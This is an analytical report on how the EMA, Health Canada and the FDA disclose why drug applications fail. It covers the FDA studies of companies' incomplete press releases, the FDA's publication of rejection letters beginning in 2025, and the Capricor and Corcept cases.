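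Trial design and efficacy problems often occurred together. A badly designed trial may be unable to show whether a drug works. Some companies tested their drug without a comparison group even though a randomised trial was feasible. Others followed patients for too short a time, relied on a laboratory measure with no established link to patients' health, or searched for a benefit in subgroups after the main analysis.

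Manufacturing problems were about twice as common among withdrawn applications as among refused ones. Pennings and colleagues suggest that companies often cannot fix a production process during the pauses in the EMA's review, so they withdraw, do the work and apply again. The difference could also arise because the refused applications had gone through the whole review, which gave those companies more time to settle such problems before the final opinion.

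These figures are relevant to Scott Gottlieb's argument that many American rejection letters concern manufacturing faults and would be of little use to doctors. In Europe, manufacturing faults alone seldom seem to prevent a new medicine's approval. Only three of the 47 applications had no recorded clinical concern, and the company behind one of them withdrew it for commercial reasons before the committee sent its first questions. The comparison is rough, since the FDA may send a rejection letter over a problem that a company in Europe would have fixed while the review clock was stopped.

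Hitsch and Seifert found a similar pattern in a larger sample. They recorded 1,040 objections and other comments from the EMA across the 330 withdrawals. Doubts about efficacy made up a third of them, and concerns about patient safety made up 14%. Tafuri and colleagues counted 156 major objections among the failures from 2003 to 2010, 106 of them about clinical efficacy. Efficacy has apparently remained the main reason for failure for two decades, even though every developer can read why earlier applications failed.

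### Gaps in the European record

The EMA does not publish a full report on every failed application. Pennings and colleagues found no assessment report for three of the 31 withdrawals, and no detailed report for two of the 16 applications with a negative opinion. They caution that the published reports are redacted and edited, so they may not include everything that influenced the committee. Hitsch and Seifert also found incomplete data, and summaries that differed in how much they explained about the trials.

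For withdrawals, the public sees only an unfinished assessment. Nineteen of the 31 companies in Pennings and colleagues' study withdrew without answering the committee's latest questions, nine after the first list and ten after the second. The companies might have had good answers to some of the objections in their reports. This partly supports the American objection that publication comes too early for companies to respond, although these companies could have replied and chose to withdraw.

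The reports can also take a long time to appear. The 16 applications that received a negative opinion spent an average of 523 days under review, including pauses while companies prepared their answers. Until the opinion, outsiders could learn little more from the EMA's monthly list than that a review was under way. Investors and patients had to rely on the company for news of the committee's questions.

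### Canada's shorter explanations

Canada's national regulator, Health Canada, has posted the outcomes of new drug applications since December 2015. It discloses every failure, including withdrawals, but explains very little about them. In *New drug submissions in Canada*, Lexchin (2023) looked up every application for a wholly new drug that ended between December 2015 and December 2022, and compared the unsuccessful ones with the decisions of the FDA and the EMA.

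Health Canada approved 257 of the 272 new drugs. Companies withdrew their applications for 13 of the other 15, and the regulator rejected two. In 11 cases the company withdrew after Health Canada had found problems that would have prevented approval, but the regulator generally gave few details or none. For the circulation drug cilostazol, for example, it cited "some deficiencies in the package that would have precluded issuing an approval".

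Patients can learn from that sentence that the company did not simply change its mind, but not whether the drug was dangerous, ineffective or badly made. Health Canada was a little more specific about aducanumab, explaining that the efficacy and safety data did not support a clinical benefit. A European reader could consult a full assessment report on the same drug.

Lexchin's study also shows how secrecy at one regulator limits research on all of them. The FDA had approved seven of the 15 drugs, but he could not find the other eight on its website. Because the FDA did not disclose the applications it turned down, he could not tell whether it had rejected these drugs or their makers had never applied. But when a drug was missing from the EMA's site, he could infer that its maker had probably not applied there.

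For ten of the drugs, the EMA had reached a decision or the company had withdrawn its application. The EMA approved six that had failed in Canada. Lexchin judged that the two regulators had considered similar evidence in five of the ten cases, and in two of those five they reached different outcomes. He thought differences in regulatory culture might partly explain this. With so few drugs, and one researcher judging whether the evidence was similar, this is only suggestive. But published reasons matter more when regulators can disagree about the same data, because they let readers see where the regulators differ.

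### Whether the feared harms appeared

Opponents of disclosure in the United States predicted that it would help rivals, hurt small companies and discourage drug development. The EMA has been publicly explaining its refusals for nearly 21 years, which is long enough for any severe damage to have become visible.

Companies have kept applying for authorisation. Hitsch and Seifert counted 1,215 medicines that received EU-wide authorisation between 2006 and 2024 and still had it in April 2026. In 2025 the EMA also received 68 requests to join PRIME, a voluntary scheme that supports promising medicines during development, up 17% from 2024, according to its *Key figures in 2025*.

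This makes a large fall in applications unlikely but does not rule out a small one. A company that avoided the EMA to keep its data private would give up one of the world's largest drug markets, so most would apply even if they disliked the rules. Small companies with a single risky drug are the most likely to be put off, and none of these studies include companies that never applied. Researchers also lack a comparison group, because the EU did not introduce publication in some countries or for some drugs first.

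The record also provides some evidence on whether companies time their withdrawals to avoid publicity. The surest way to prevent a report is to withdraw before day 120, when the CHMP adopts its first one. Only one of the 31 companies in Pennings and colleagues' study did so, after another company had bought it. The rest stayed until they had the committee's questions, although they knew the EMA would normally publish its assessment. This does not show that companies are indifferent to publication, because they have less reason to withdraw before receiving those questions.

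Publication may affect whether companies withdraw their applications. Pennings and colleagues suggest that some withdraw to avoid the reputational damage of a formal negative opinion, since they can present a withdrawal as a change of strategy. Withdrawal also leads to a less extensive report. Others may stay in a review they expect to lose so that they can influence the wording of the final document. These are reasonable guesses from people who advise companies, but the study did not test them.

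None of these studies measured whether rivals gained from the published reports, whether investors abandoned small companies because of them, or whether reviewers wrote more cautiously because the public would read their work. Even if they had, harm would be hard to separate from benefit, because a rival that avoids a rejected trial design also spares patients from joining a trial that could not answer its question.

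Publication in Europe also reduces what American companies could lose from disclosure at home. When a company applies to both regulators and fails in Europe, competitors can already read much of the case against its drug on the EMA's website. They would learn more from an FDA letter if the two agencies had different objections, or if the company had applied only in the United States.

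## What companies said about rejections and what the letters said

FDA staff have twice compared companies' public statements with the agency's confidential letters, in a 2015 study of rejection letters and a 2021 study of refuse-to-file letters. Both times, they found that companies had left out most of the agency's reasons. The FDA cited the 2015 results when it began publishing letters in July 2025.

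### The 2015 study of rejection letters

Peter Lurie, then the FDA's associate commissioner for public health strategy and analysis, led the first study, *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015). It examined 61 applications, 48 for drugs and 13 for biologics, for which the agency's drug centre initially sent a rejection letter between 11 August 2008 and 27 June 2013.

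The researchers broke each letter into separate statements, each describing one problem with the application. *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected* (Gaffney, 2015) gives the example of a letter that faults a drug's safety, effectiveness and manufacturing, which would contain three statements. Most real letters were more detailed, and the 61 letters contained 687 statements in total, or about 11 each.

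The researchers sorted the statements into seven domains and 64 subdomains. A law firm's summary, *Reasons for FDA Drug Rejections Hidden from Investors and Public*, lists efficacy, safety, clinical pharmacology (how a drug and the body affect each other), manufacturing and labelling among the domains. The researchers then divided the companies' press releases into statements in the same way and looked for matches.

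The definition of a match, which Karst and Torrente quote, was broad. It accepted any statement in a press release that "covered the same issues" as one in the letter. A company that mentioned a question about heart safety would presumably have been counted as matching the letter even if it left out how serious the FDA thought the problem was.

The table gives the main results. The figure for the other five domains comes from subtracting efficacy and safety from the total.

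| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| FDA statements that a press release matched | 93 of 687 (14%) |
| Statements on efficacy | 30 of 191 (16%) |
| Statements on safety | 22 of 150 (15%) |
| Statements in the other five domains | 41 of 346 (12%) |
| Letters with no press release | 11 of 61 (18%) |
| Letters whose press release matched none of the FDA's statements | 13 of 61 (21%) |
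| Calls for a new safety or efficacy trial that a press release matched | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Findings of higher mortality that a press release mentioned | 1 of 7 (14%) |

For 24 of the 61 letters (39%), the public learned none of the FDA's reasons from a press release, because the company either issued no release or issued one that matched nothing in the letter.

Twenty-nine of the letters cited deficiencies in both safety and efficacy, and only 13% cited neither. Few letters in this sample were therefore purely about manufacturing, the kind Scott Gottlieb thought unhelpful to doctors, although some of the safety and efficacy deficiencies may have been minor.

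The mortality result is the most troubling. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who received the drug, but only one company mentioned this in its press release. Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) described the deaths as the reason for these rejections, but the study's abstract says only that the letters reported higher mortality. Some of the differences may have been due to chance, especially if the trials were small. Still, people who had taken one of the other six drugs in a trial would surely have wanted to know about the deaths, and outsiders had no way to identify those drugs.

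The researchers also looked at companies' filings with the SEC, the financial markets regulator. Companies had mentioned 33 of the letters in both a press release and a filing, and seven of those filings contained more information from the letter than the press release did. According to the law firm's summary, including the filings raised the number of matches only from 93 to 101, or 15% of the FDA's statements.

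Companies were more likely to issue a press release about a rejection when the drug was a biologic. They were also more likely to do so when it was the first in a new family of medicines, according to a Reuters story carried by The Rheumatologist. Investors were probably following those drugs more closely.

### How people misread the 14% figure

Companies' press releases matched 14% of the 687 statements in the FDA's letters. This figure is often misquoted as the share of press release statements that matched the letters. Gaffney wrote that 14% of press statements matched what the FDA had said, which would mean that companies had invented most of what they told the public. BioPharma Dive wrote that only 14% of press release statements matched the letter "completely", but the researchers did not require a complete match. A press release could be entirely true and still match only one of a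 letter's 11 statements.

The 14% figure combines the statements from all 61 letters, so it cannot show how many press releases gave a full account of the letter. The 93 matches could have come from a few very thorough press releases or from many that each mentioned one or two problems.

RAPS's *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters* contained a similar error in 2025. It reported that 85% of companies had not mentioned safety and efficacy concerns, but the study found that companies had left out 85% of the FDA's statements about safety and efficacy, mentioning 52 of 341. The FDA gave the figure correctly in its July announcement, quoted in Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Embraces “Radical Transparency” by Publishing CRLs*, but its wording was slightly off. It described what companies left out "when announcing publicly" that they had been turned down, while the total includes statements from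 letters that companies never announced in a press release.

Thirteen of the 50 press releases (26%) matched nothing in the letters. The study's abstract gives the figure as 21% because it divides the 13 releases by the 61 letters. Of those 61 letters, 32 (52%) included a demand for a new trial. BioPharma Dive reported this as 59%, which is the share of those 32 demands that companies disclosed.

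### Refuse-to-file letters

Companies disclosed even less when the FDA declined to begin a full review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) covers 2,475 applications submitted from 2008 to 2017 for drugs and for new uses of drugs already on sale. The FDA sent 103 refuse-to-file letters for 98 of these applications (4%).

Two researchers independently identified the FDA's reasons in each letter and sorted them into seven domains. They agreed 91% of the time and resolved their disagreements by discussion. They then searched press releases and SEC filings up to July 2019 for any mention of the letters. As in the 2015 study, they counted even a general or partial mention of a reason as disclosure.

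Companies disclosed 16 of the 103 letters (16%), typically within a week. For 11 of those, they gave at least one of the FDA's reasons. Altogether they disclosed 35 of the 644 reasons (5%), including 11 of the 196 that concerned safety or efficacy. No company published a full letter.

Chahal and colleagues classed 84% of the reasons given in the letters as scientific or technical and the rest as legal or organisational. Manufacturing and quality made up 19% of the reasons, safety 16% and efficacy 15%. In 27 letters the FDA noted that the company had not followed advice it received before applying, most often about trial design, and none of the companies disclosed this.

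Companies disclosed especially little about rejections of new uses for drugs already on the market. The FDA sent 27 letters about applications for such uses, giving 182 reasons for rejection. Companies disclosed two of the letters and none of the reasons. Doctors and patients might need the information most in these cases, a point also made about rejection letters by Barbara Mintzes, a pharmacy researcher at the University of Sydney who wrote an editorial accompanying the 2015 study.

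The FDA released some of the letters itself after approving the drugs, but this took a median of 34 months. By July 2019 the public could learn of 37 of the 103 letters from the company, the agency or both. The other 66 remained undisclosed. Many may have stayed that way because companies had not resubmitted 37 of the 98 applications, though more than six years had typically passed since the first letter.

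### Do the numbers hold up?

The 11 letters without a press release made little difference to the match rate in the 2015 study. Their statements count towards the total but cannot be matched, which lowers the rate. If those letters were of average length, leaving them out would raise the rate from 14% to about 17%. To raise it to 25%, they would have to contain about 29 statements each, more than twice the average.

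For refuse-to-file letters the objection is much stronger. Most of the 644 reasons were in the 87 letters that companies never mentioned. If the 16 disclosed letters were of average length, they contained about 100 reasons, and companies revealed about a third of them. The true share may be higher, because most disclosures came from companies listed on American stock markets, and letters to those companies tended to contain fewer reasons. The 14% figure therefore reflects companies usually announcing a rejection but leaving out most of the reasons, while the 5% figure reflects companies usually not disclosing refuse-to-file letters at all.

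Karst and Torrente raised a more serious problem. The 2015 study gave every statement the same weight, so an objection to a sentence on the label could count as much as a failed trial. They complained that the researchers did not say how many of the FDA's reasons were "material" to investors, and argued that this made the statistics "largely uninformative". A company that disclosed the one problem likely to keep its drug off the market, but omitted ten it could fix in a month, would have scored poorly despite telling investors most of what they needed to know.

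Companies do seem to have been more likely to disclose some of the bigger problems. They disclosed 19 of the 32 demands for a new trial (59%), compared with 14% of all statements in the letters. They left out the other 13 demands, even though a new trial is an important requirement, at least for a small company that depends on one drug.

Other results fit the lawyers' explanation less well. Companies disclosed 15% of safety and efficacy problems and 12% of problems in other domains. The difference should have been much larger if they had mainly been leaving out trivia. The comparison is rough, because a safety statement can be minor and a manufacturing fault can prevent approval. But only one company in seven mentioned higher mortality, which is hard to see as trivial.

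The lawyers also objected that the researchers had not said how many of the companies had to report to the SEC. Chahal and colleagues did break down their results this way:

| Company that received the refuse-to-file letter | Letters disclosed | Reasons disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Listed on an American stock market | 14 of 42 (33%) | 20 of 194 (10%) |
| Private | 1 of 35 (3%) | 5 of 273 (2%) |
| Foreign, not listed in the United States | 1 of 26 (4%) | 10 of 177 (6%) |

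Listed companies were about ten times as likely as the others to disclose a letter, which suggests that securities law and pressure from investors had some effect. Even so, they did not disclose two-thirds of the letters they received. The researchers did not check foreign companies' filings with their home regulators, so the table may understate how often those companies disclosed letters.

Some of those letters may not have been material to investors. Companies with more than 1,250 employees disclosed two of the 235 reasons they received, while smaller ones disclosed 33 of 408. The large companies may have been right that these setbacks did not matter to their shareholders, but patients waiting for the drug had no less interest in the reasons. A materiality test can show whether a company met its duty to investors, but it is little help in judging whether the public had the information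 it needed.

Outsiders could not recode the letters to check either study's results, because the researchers worked for the FDA and the letters were secret. Chahal and colleagues also removed anything that could identify a drug or company, so a company could not tell whether its own press release was among those that matched nothing in the letters.

The researchers also had a stake in the subject. Lurie and colleagues argued in their paper that disclosing the letters would help correct misperceptions about the FDA's decisions. Karst and Torrente, who were writing for the industry and were hardly neutral themselves, called it an advocacy piece by a "hardly unbiased agency". The 2021 team included two of the same researchers, Harinder Singh Chahal and Daniel Sigelman. Lurie now runs the Center for Science in the Public Interest, whose *FDA releases denial letters for unapproved drugs, a step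 toward transparency* welcomed the letters' release.

This is a reason to be more cautious about some of the numbers than others. The total of 687 statements depends on how finely the researchers divided the letters. Five flaws in one trial could count as one statement or five, and a company that referred to the trial only in general terms might match all of them or just one. The 91% agreement in the 2021 study is reassuring, but it shows only that two FDA employees read the letters in much the same way. Checking whether a company issued a press release, or whether it mentioned that more patients had died, takes much less judgement. Bias could overturn those findings only if it came close to fabrication, which nobody has alleged.

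### Omission and misrepresentation

In July 2025 the FDA said that companies "often misrepresent the rationale" for its decisions, in a statement quoted in Business Law Today's *Reconciling FDA ‘Radical Transparency’ and SEC Disclosure Requirements*. The agency was going further than its researchers had, because the two studies measured omissions and did not count how many companies had said something false or left readers with a false impression.

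Lurie himself made the milder claim in 2015 that the statements companies did make were typically accurate but incomplete (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2015). Gabriela Lenarczyk, a legal researcher at the University of Copenhagen who favours publishing the letters, similarly told Craven (2026) in an interview that company statements "may be accurate but are, unsurprisingly, selective" (*Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*).

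But a selective statement can mislead even when every word is true. If a company says that the FDA wants changes to the label, and leaves out that the agency also found the main trial unconvincing, readers will reasonably conclude that approval is close. A company that says only that it received a rejection letter and is studying it tells readers little, but gives them less reason to believe something false. In the 2015 results, the two companies would look roughly the same, because each omitted most of the letter.

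Some press releases were unclear even about the outcome. In *Public Rarely Knows Why FDA Rejects New Drugs* (Rapaport, 2015), Lurie said that only a minority of press releases made clear that the company could not begin selling the drug. Professional investors know what a complete response letter is, but patients may not, and they can't work it out from the name.

One anecdote suggests that a company did worse than omit the FDA's reasons. In BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, described a company that kept telling investors it needed more clarity about why the FDA had rejected its drug. Baral later obtained the rejection letter and the minutes of the company's meetings with the agency, and found that the FDA's position had been clear and consistent. Her account shows that a company could do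 this without being contradicted, but not how many companies did.

The evidence therefore shows that companies' accounts were badly incomplete, sometimes about matters as serious as deaths, but it doesn't support the word "often" in the FDA's accusation. To test that, researchers would have to compare each press release with its letter and judge what an ordinary reader of the release would have believed.

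### Since the letters became public

Outsiders can now make that comparison for many rejections. The law firm Debevoise warned companies in *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) that investors can check their press releases, earnings calls and SEC filings against the FDA's own words. The archive also includes some much older letters, one of them from 2002, so it may be possible to check part of the 2015 study's sample.

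No published study appears to have repeated the comparison using the released letters. Citeline has sorted 89 of them by type of application and problem, which helps explain why drugs fail but doesn't show what companies said about the rejections. In Europe, Hitsch and Seifert compared companies' stated reasons for withdrawing with the regulator's view, but only in broad categories, and Pennings and colleagues examined only the regulator's objections.

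So far the evidence consists only of impressions. Baral told BioSpace that companies seem to be giving more detail about rejections, but she had not seen a formal quantitative analysis. She said investors' response to publication had been "unanimously positive". Her colleague Joe Thome cautioned that redactions still leave room for different interpretations, and that a letter may not reflect years of earlier discussions with the agency. The minutes of those discussions remain private.

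A repeat study would face several problems. Many of the released letters concern drugs that the FDA later approved, and their makers may have had less to hide than companies whose drugs were never approved. Redactions could conceal some of the statements that researchers need to count. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, expects the FDA to write its letters differently now that it knows the public will read them. If the agency includes fewer minor complaints, the match rate will rise even if companies are no more candid. The supply of new letters may also have stopped, since the FDA appears to have paused publication again, according to Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

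No study seems to have measured how share prices react when the FDA publishes a rejection letter. The closest is Schuster's (2026) Princeton undergraduate thesis, *How the FDA Moves Markets*, which is about companies' own announcements. She matched press releases about approvals and rejections from 2010 to 2024 with minute-by-minute share prices of biotechnology companies. She looked for abnormal returns (price changes beyond those expected from ordinary market movements) and changes in volatility (how sharply prices swing).

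She found limited evidence of significant abnormal returns, but volatility rose, particularly after rejections, and often stayed high. She may have found no clear fall in prices after rejections because companies announced many of them outside trading hours, so prices had already moved by the time the market opened. Rises and falls could also have offset each other, since a rejection is sometimes better news than investors feared. For example, Boggs (2026) reported in *Regulatory clarity lifts Aquestive despite CRL for Anaphylm* that shares in Aquestive Therapeutics rose 39% on the day in February 2026 that investors learned of its rejection.

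The thesis cannot show that secrecy caused the higher volatility. Investors may have known that a drug had been rejected but not how serious the problems were, but the volatility is equally consistent with investors knowing the reasons and disagreeing about how to interpret them.

A better test would use cases where the company announced the rejection first and the FDA released the letter days later. If the share price moved sharply when the letter appeared, the company had probably left out something investors cared about. If it barely moved, either the announcement had covered what mattered to them or they had already guessed the rest. This test would also largely answer Karst and Torrente, because investors' reactions would show which omissions were material.

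## The FDA begins publishing rejection letters, July 2025 to March 2026

The FDA began publishing its rejection letters in two steps. In July 2025 it posted about 200 letters for drugs it had later approved, most of which were already on its website. In September it posted 89 letters for drugs it had not approved, and promised to release new ones promptly. Only the second step broke with the old policy, though the agency described both as "radical transparency."

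### July 2025: letters for approved drugs

On 10 July 2025 the FDA announced that it had published more than 200 rejection letters for applications submitted between 2020 and 2024. The commissioner, Marty Makary, said that drug developers had been "playing a guessing game" and that both they and "capital markets" wanted predictability. In a LinkedIn post the same day, reproduced in OncoDaily's *Marty Makary*, he argued that companies had repeated the same mistakes for decades because the lessons of earlier rejections stayed hidden.

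Little in the July release was new. A 2007 law already requires the FDA to put its review documents online, including any rejection letters, within 30 days of approving a wholly new drug or of receiving a third request for the documents. Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?*, found that the vast majority of the July letters had already been published this way. BioCentury's *FDA's CRL transparency not as radical as it seems* (2025) reported that all of them had. *Improved Public Information About FDA Rejection Letters* (2025), in the drug-safety newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, put the number of new letters at about 14 and quoted a former FDA official who called the release "the lowest of the low-hanging fruit".

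The release did make the letters easier to find. Earlier that year the FDA had laid off staff who posted review documents, and Wicks and Butler noted that some approval packages were still missing from its website, which may be why a few of the July letters had not been public before. But the agency had justified publication partly by accusing companies of misrepresenting their rejections, and a letter about a drug already on sale does little to correct what a company says about one still awaiting approval.

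Makary responded to this criticism the next day. In a television interview quoted in Ropes & Gray's *FDA Commissioner Makary Promises Real Time Release of Complete Response Letters* (2025), he said future publication was "going to be real-time".

### September 2025: letters for unapproved drugs

On 4 September the FDA posted 89 letters that it had sent since the start of 2024, about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency, Act II*, called this a significant change in policy, because the agency had never before opened such letters to the public. (The partial release in 2011 was an exception.)

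The FDA also promised to publish new rejection letters promptly after sending them and, when it approved a drug, to release all the earlier letters about that application. It would also publish batches of older letters about withdrawn or abandoned applications. It would black out trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details, but leave in company names.

Makary said the letters would speed up the development of treatments, give "complete context to investors and shareholders" and restore public trust. The agency also cited a May 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to release scientific information likely to substantially affect important public policies or private decisions.

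He had given a more basic reason in an FDA podcast in July, quoted in BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA's Real-Time CRL Disclosures*. He said companies own their proprietary information but "don't own the thinking of the FDA reviewers". He made an exception for trade secrets such as manufacturing details. The principle is appealing but hard to apply when a reviewer's reasoning rests on trial results the company has never published. Lawyers also doubted that the FDA could change its practice without changing its regulations, and this dispute led to a pause in 2026.

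The FDA did not define "promptly", and its speed varied widely. Later in September, BioSpace found that no letters had appeared for drugs rejected since the announcement. A letter to Corcept Therapeutics became public about a month after the company received its rejection. In April 2026, the agency published a letter to Replimune on the day of its decision.

### What the database contains

The letters are on openFDA, the agency's site for public data, where readers can search them or download them in separate sets for approved and unapproved drugs. The database covers applications for new drugs and biologics, so it leaves out most generic drugs, which go through a different kind of application. It also leaves out refuse-to-file letters, which companies had been even less likely to disclose.

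It also leaves out the companies' replies and the minutes of their meetings with the agency. If a company withdraws its application before the FDA has sent a rejection letter, there is no letter to publish. In that situation, the EMA would normally publish the last assessment its committee had adopted.

At first, the technical notes on the database's FDA page listed its update frequency as "Infrequently" and its coverage as 2020 to 2024, although it already held letters from 2025.

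Wicks and Butler found that the FDA had left most of the clinical and statistical criticism in the September letters readable but blacked out most of the criticism of manufacturing. The agency had long treated letters for approved drugs the same way. This division is reasonable in principle.

Rachel Turow, who heads the FDA practice at the law firm Skadden, told BioSpace that the FDA's redactions looked "somewhat inconsistent and haphazard". The FDA hid the names of the officials who wrote the September letters, though it had left such names in the July ones, according to BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters*.

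Companies might have caught some mistakes if the FDA had asked them to check the redactions, but Jungman (2025), in *(Update) FDA releasing CRLs for unapproved drugs and biologics*, an analysis from the law firm Hogan Lovells, knew of no company that had been asked. The EMA, by contrast, consults the company before it publishes an assessment report. Hogan Lovells advised companies to tell the FDA which passages they considered confidential as soon as they received a rejection letter. PhRMA, the industry's main trade group, told BioSpace that it supported more transparency but wanted the FDA to work with companies on redaction.

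### Applications that nobody had heard of

After the September release, Hogan Lovells compared the letters with press releases, news articles and the companies' investor materials. In roughly two dozen cases, the public appeared not to have known about the application until the FDA published the letter. That is about a quarter of the batch, if each of these applications had one letter. Jungman pointed out that revealing these applications raises the question of whether the FDA is complying with its own confidentiality rule, section 314.430.

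Two dozen is more than one might expect from how often companies announced their filings in earlier research. But the September batch is not really comparable with the filings in that research, because it consisted entirely of rejected applications, and companies may be less likely to publicise applications they are unsure about.

The FDA's complaint about misrepresentation does not easily apply to these cases, because a company that has said nothing about an application has not misrepresented it. The justification for publishing these letters must therefore be their value to patients, doctors and other developers. The possible harm to the company is also greater, since competitors learn that the product exists as well as what its faults are.

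### When the company had already said most of it

For well-known drugs, many of the 89 letters contained little news. BioSpace compared several with what the companies had announced at the time, and PharmaVoice did the same for two letters from a later batch, released in July 2026. The companies differed widely in how much they had disclosed.

| Drug and company | What the company had announced | What was new in the letter |
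|---|---|---|
| Glepaglutide (Zealand Pharma) | Most of the details | Little |
| Odronextamab (Regeneron) | A problem at an outside factory, not specific to the drug | Little |
| Kresladi (Rocket Pharmaceuticals) | The FDA wanted more manufacturing information | Nothing, because the FDA had redacted most of the letter |
| Elamipretide (Stealth BioTherapeutics) | The rejection, without the FDA's specific concerns | A trial that missed its main goals, faults at the factory, and a suggested route to approval |
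| Orviglance (Ascelia Pharma) | The FDA wanted more clinical data and documents | Possible bias in how the company had its scans read a second time |
| RelabotulinumtoxinA (Galderma) | Factory problems, including one with analytical methods, and no safety or efficacy concerns | Less than the company had announced |

Zealand and Regeneron disclosed why the FDA rejected their drugs, contrary to the idea that companies routinely hide the reasons. Galderma's announcement was more informative than the published letter, from which the FDA had removed nearly everything except the statement that inspectors had found deficiencies. Readers may still have to rely on the company for details of manufacturing problems.

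Days after the FDA published Ascelia's rejection letter, the company responded with an update that described the agency's concerns more fully. Ascelia's drug helps doctors see liver tumours on scans. A first group of specialists had read the scans and not found the drug superior, so the company had three new readers examine them. The FDA thought that knowledge of the earlier results might have biased the new readers' training. Ascelia replied that the new readers were independent and had known nothing of those results.

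The letter to Lykos Therapeutics, which had sought approval for MDMA as part of a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, attracted the most curiosity in September. Much of the controversy was already public because an advisory committee had debated the drug in 2024, but in the letter the FDA itself explained a serious gap in the safety data. Lykos had not submitted information on drug effects that patients or therapists considered "positive or favorable", which the agency needed to judge the potential for abuse. The FDA recommended another trial and an audit of safety concerns, including an allegation that a therapist had abused a patient.

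### Capricor's deramiocel

Deramiocel is a treatment made from donated heart cells. Capricor Therapeutics developed it for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that mainly affects boys and gradually destroys their muscles, including the heart. Capricor's first application sought approval for the heart disease that Duchenne causes. It relied mainly on HOPE-2, a trial that compared the drug with a placebo, and on an extension in which patients knew they were receiving the drug.

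The FDA sent Capricor its rejection letter on 9 July 2025. Two days later, Capricor (2025) reported that the application lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness, that the FDA wanted more clinical data, and that some manufacturing questions remained. The company said it was surprised because it had followed the agency's guidance and the review had gone well until then.

This was accurate but incomplete. In the published letter, quoted in CGTLive's *In Response to FDA's Release of Full CRL for Deramiocel* (2025), the FDA said that HOPE-2 had failed on its primary endpoint, the result chosen in advance as the main test of the drug, and on secondary endpoints. The primary endpoint measured arm function, not heart function. Capricor had based its case for treating the heart on analyses it devised after the trial, which the FDA did not accept as sufficient. Under the 2015 study's broad matching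 rule, Capricor's press release would probably have counted as covering the FDA's point about efficacy, even though a parent reading it would not have learned that the main trial had failed.

Capricor objected to the letter's contents and to how the FDA had published it. On 9 September, Capricor (2025) said it had received no advance notice and complained that the FDA had left out the detailed reply the company sent in July. Capricor posted the reply on its own website.

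In that reply, Capricor argued that the FDA had misread HOPE-2. The company said that the planned analysis wrongly assumed the data followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that the result for arm function was statistically significant "when analyzed with appropriate statistical techniques". A different method gave a p-value of 0.014, according to Pharmaceutical Technology, which means that a difference at least this large would occur about 14 times in 1,000 if the drug had no effect. Capricor said the FDA's finding on the clinical evidence was "written in error".

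Switching methods can be legitimate when the data violate an assumption of the original test. But a company that chooses a new method after the trial can pick from several and has a strong interest in the outcome, so the p-value is less convincing than if the company had planned that analysis beforehand. The new analysis also addresses only part of the objection, since a real effect on the arm would not prove an effect on the heart.

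Capricor had a better argument about the heart. It said that it had moved away from a heart-related primary endpoint on the FDA's advice, that HOPE-2 had still examined patients' hearts in detail, and that FDA reviewers had encouraged it at an August 2024 meeting to apply for approval for the heart condition. If so, its surprise is understandable, but outsiders cannot check this account against the letter, and encouraging a company to apply does not commit the FDA to approving its drug.

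The company then applied again with results from HOPE-3, a trial of about 104 patients, this time to treat the disease's effects on both the heart and the other muscles. In July 2026 an FDA advisory committee voted nine to three that the evidence was not substantial. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA follows experts' advice and blocks Capricor DMD therapy* (2026), members worried that Capricor had changed how it measured the main results, for example by ranking patients instead of using direct changes in the heart's pumping capacity. AJMC (2026) reported that the FDA's reviewers relied partly on an early version of the statistical plan, and that Capricor objected that this ignored later revisions.

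The FDA rejected deramiocel again in November 2026. Capricor announced on 20 November that the agency had found "clinical deficiencies" and insufficient evidence of effectiveness. In its own statement, the FDA accused the company of "serious data integrity violations" in the key study (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*). The alleged violations included breaches of blinding (the rules that keep people in a trial from knowing who is getting the drug) and changes to the statistical plan after the fact. Capricor's shares lost nearly 80% of their value in after-hours trading, though the rejection alone could have caused most of that fall.

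Capricor's chief executive, Linda Marbán, defended the integrity of the data and said that HOPE-2 and HOPE-3 had both met their primary endpoints. The FDA had published its first letter, which showed that the agency had reached the opposite conclusion about HOPE-2. The dispute over the new letter was harder to judge because the first news reports took the letter's wording from the company. Readers were therefore comparing two public statements, one of which made a grave accusation without the full evidence.

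The dispute continued in December. Corbit (2026) reports in *A Letter That Never Arrived* that Marbán criticised the FDA for describing a regulatory letter that the company says it never received. A complete public record of the correspondence would quickly settle such a disagreement, but the FDA has promised to publish only its rejection letters.

### Corcept's drug for Cushing's syndrome

The FDA's letter to Corcept is the clearest example of one that changed what investors believed. People with Cushing's syndrome have too much of the hormone cortisol for long periods, which can raise their blood pressure. Corcept applied to sell relacorilant, a pill that blocks some of cortisol's effects, to treat high blood pressure in these patients. The FDA rejected the application at the end of December 2025.

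According to Corcept's announcement, the FDA acknowledged that the company's main trial met its primary endpoint and that a second trial gave supporting evidence. But the agency could not conclude that the benefits outweighed the risks without more evidence of effectiveness. The company said it was "surprised and disappointed".

A corrected version of the letter, dated 28 January 2026, became public at the end of that month. In it, the FDA wrote that before Corcept applied, it had raised concerns with the company "on several occasions" about whether the trials could show the drug's effect on blood pressure. It said it had also told Corcept to "expect significant review issues" if it applied. Fierce Biotech concluded in *Corcept submitted lead asset for approval despite FDA flagging risk* that this contradicted the company's claim that it was shocked.

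Choudhury reported for Reuters that Corcept's shares fell 16% on Friday 30 January before recovering to close almost 11% down, at $39.87, according to the prices in BioSpace's *FDA Warned Corcept of 'Significant Review Issues' for Rejected Drug*. Investors had known about the rejection for a month, so the new information in the letter probably caused most of the fall. By the share-price test, Corcept had left out something its shareholders cared about.

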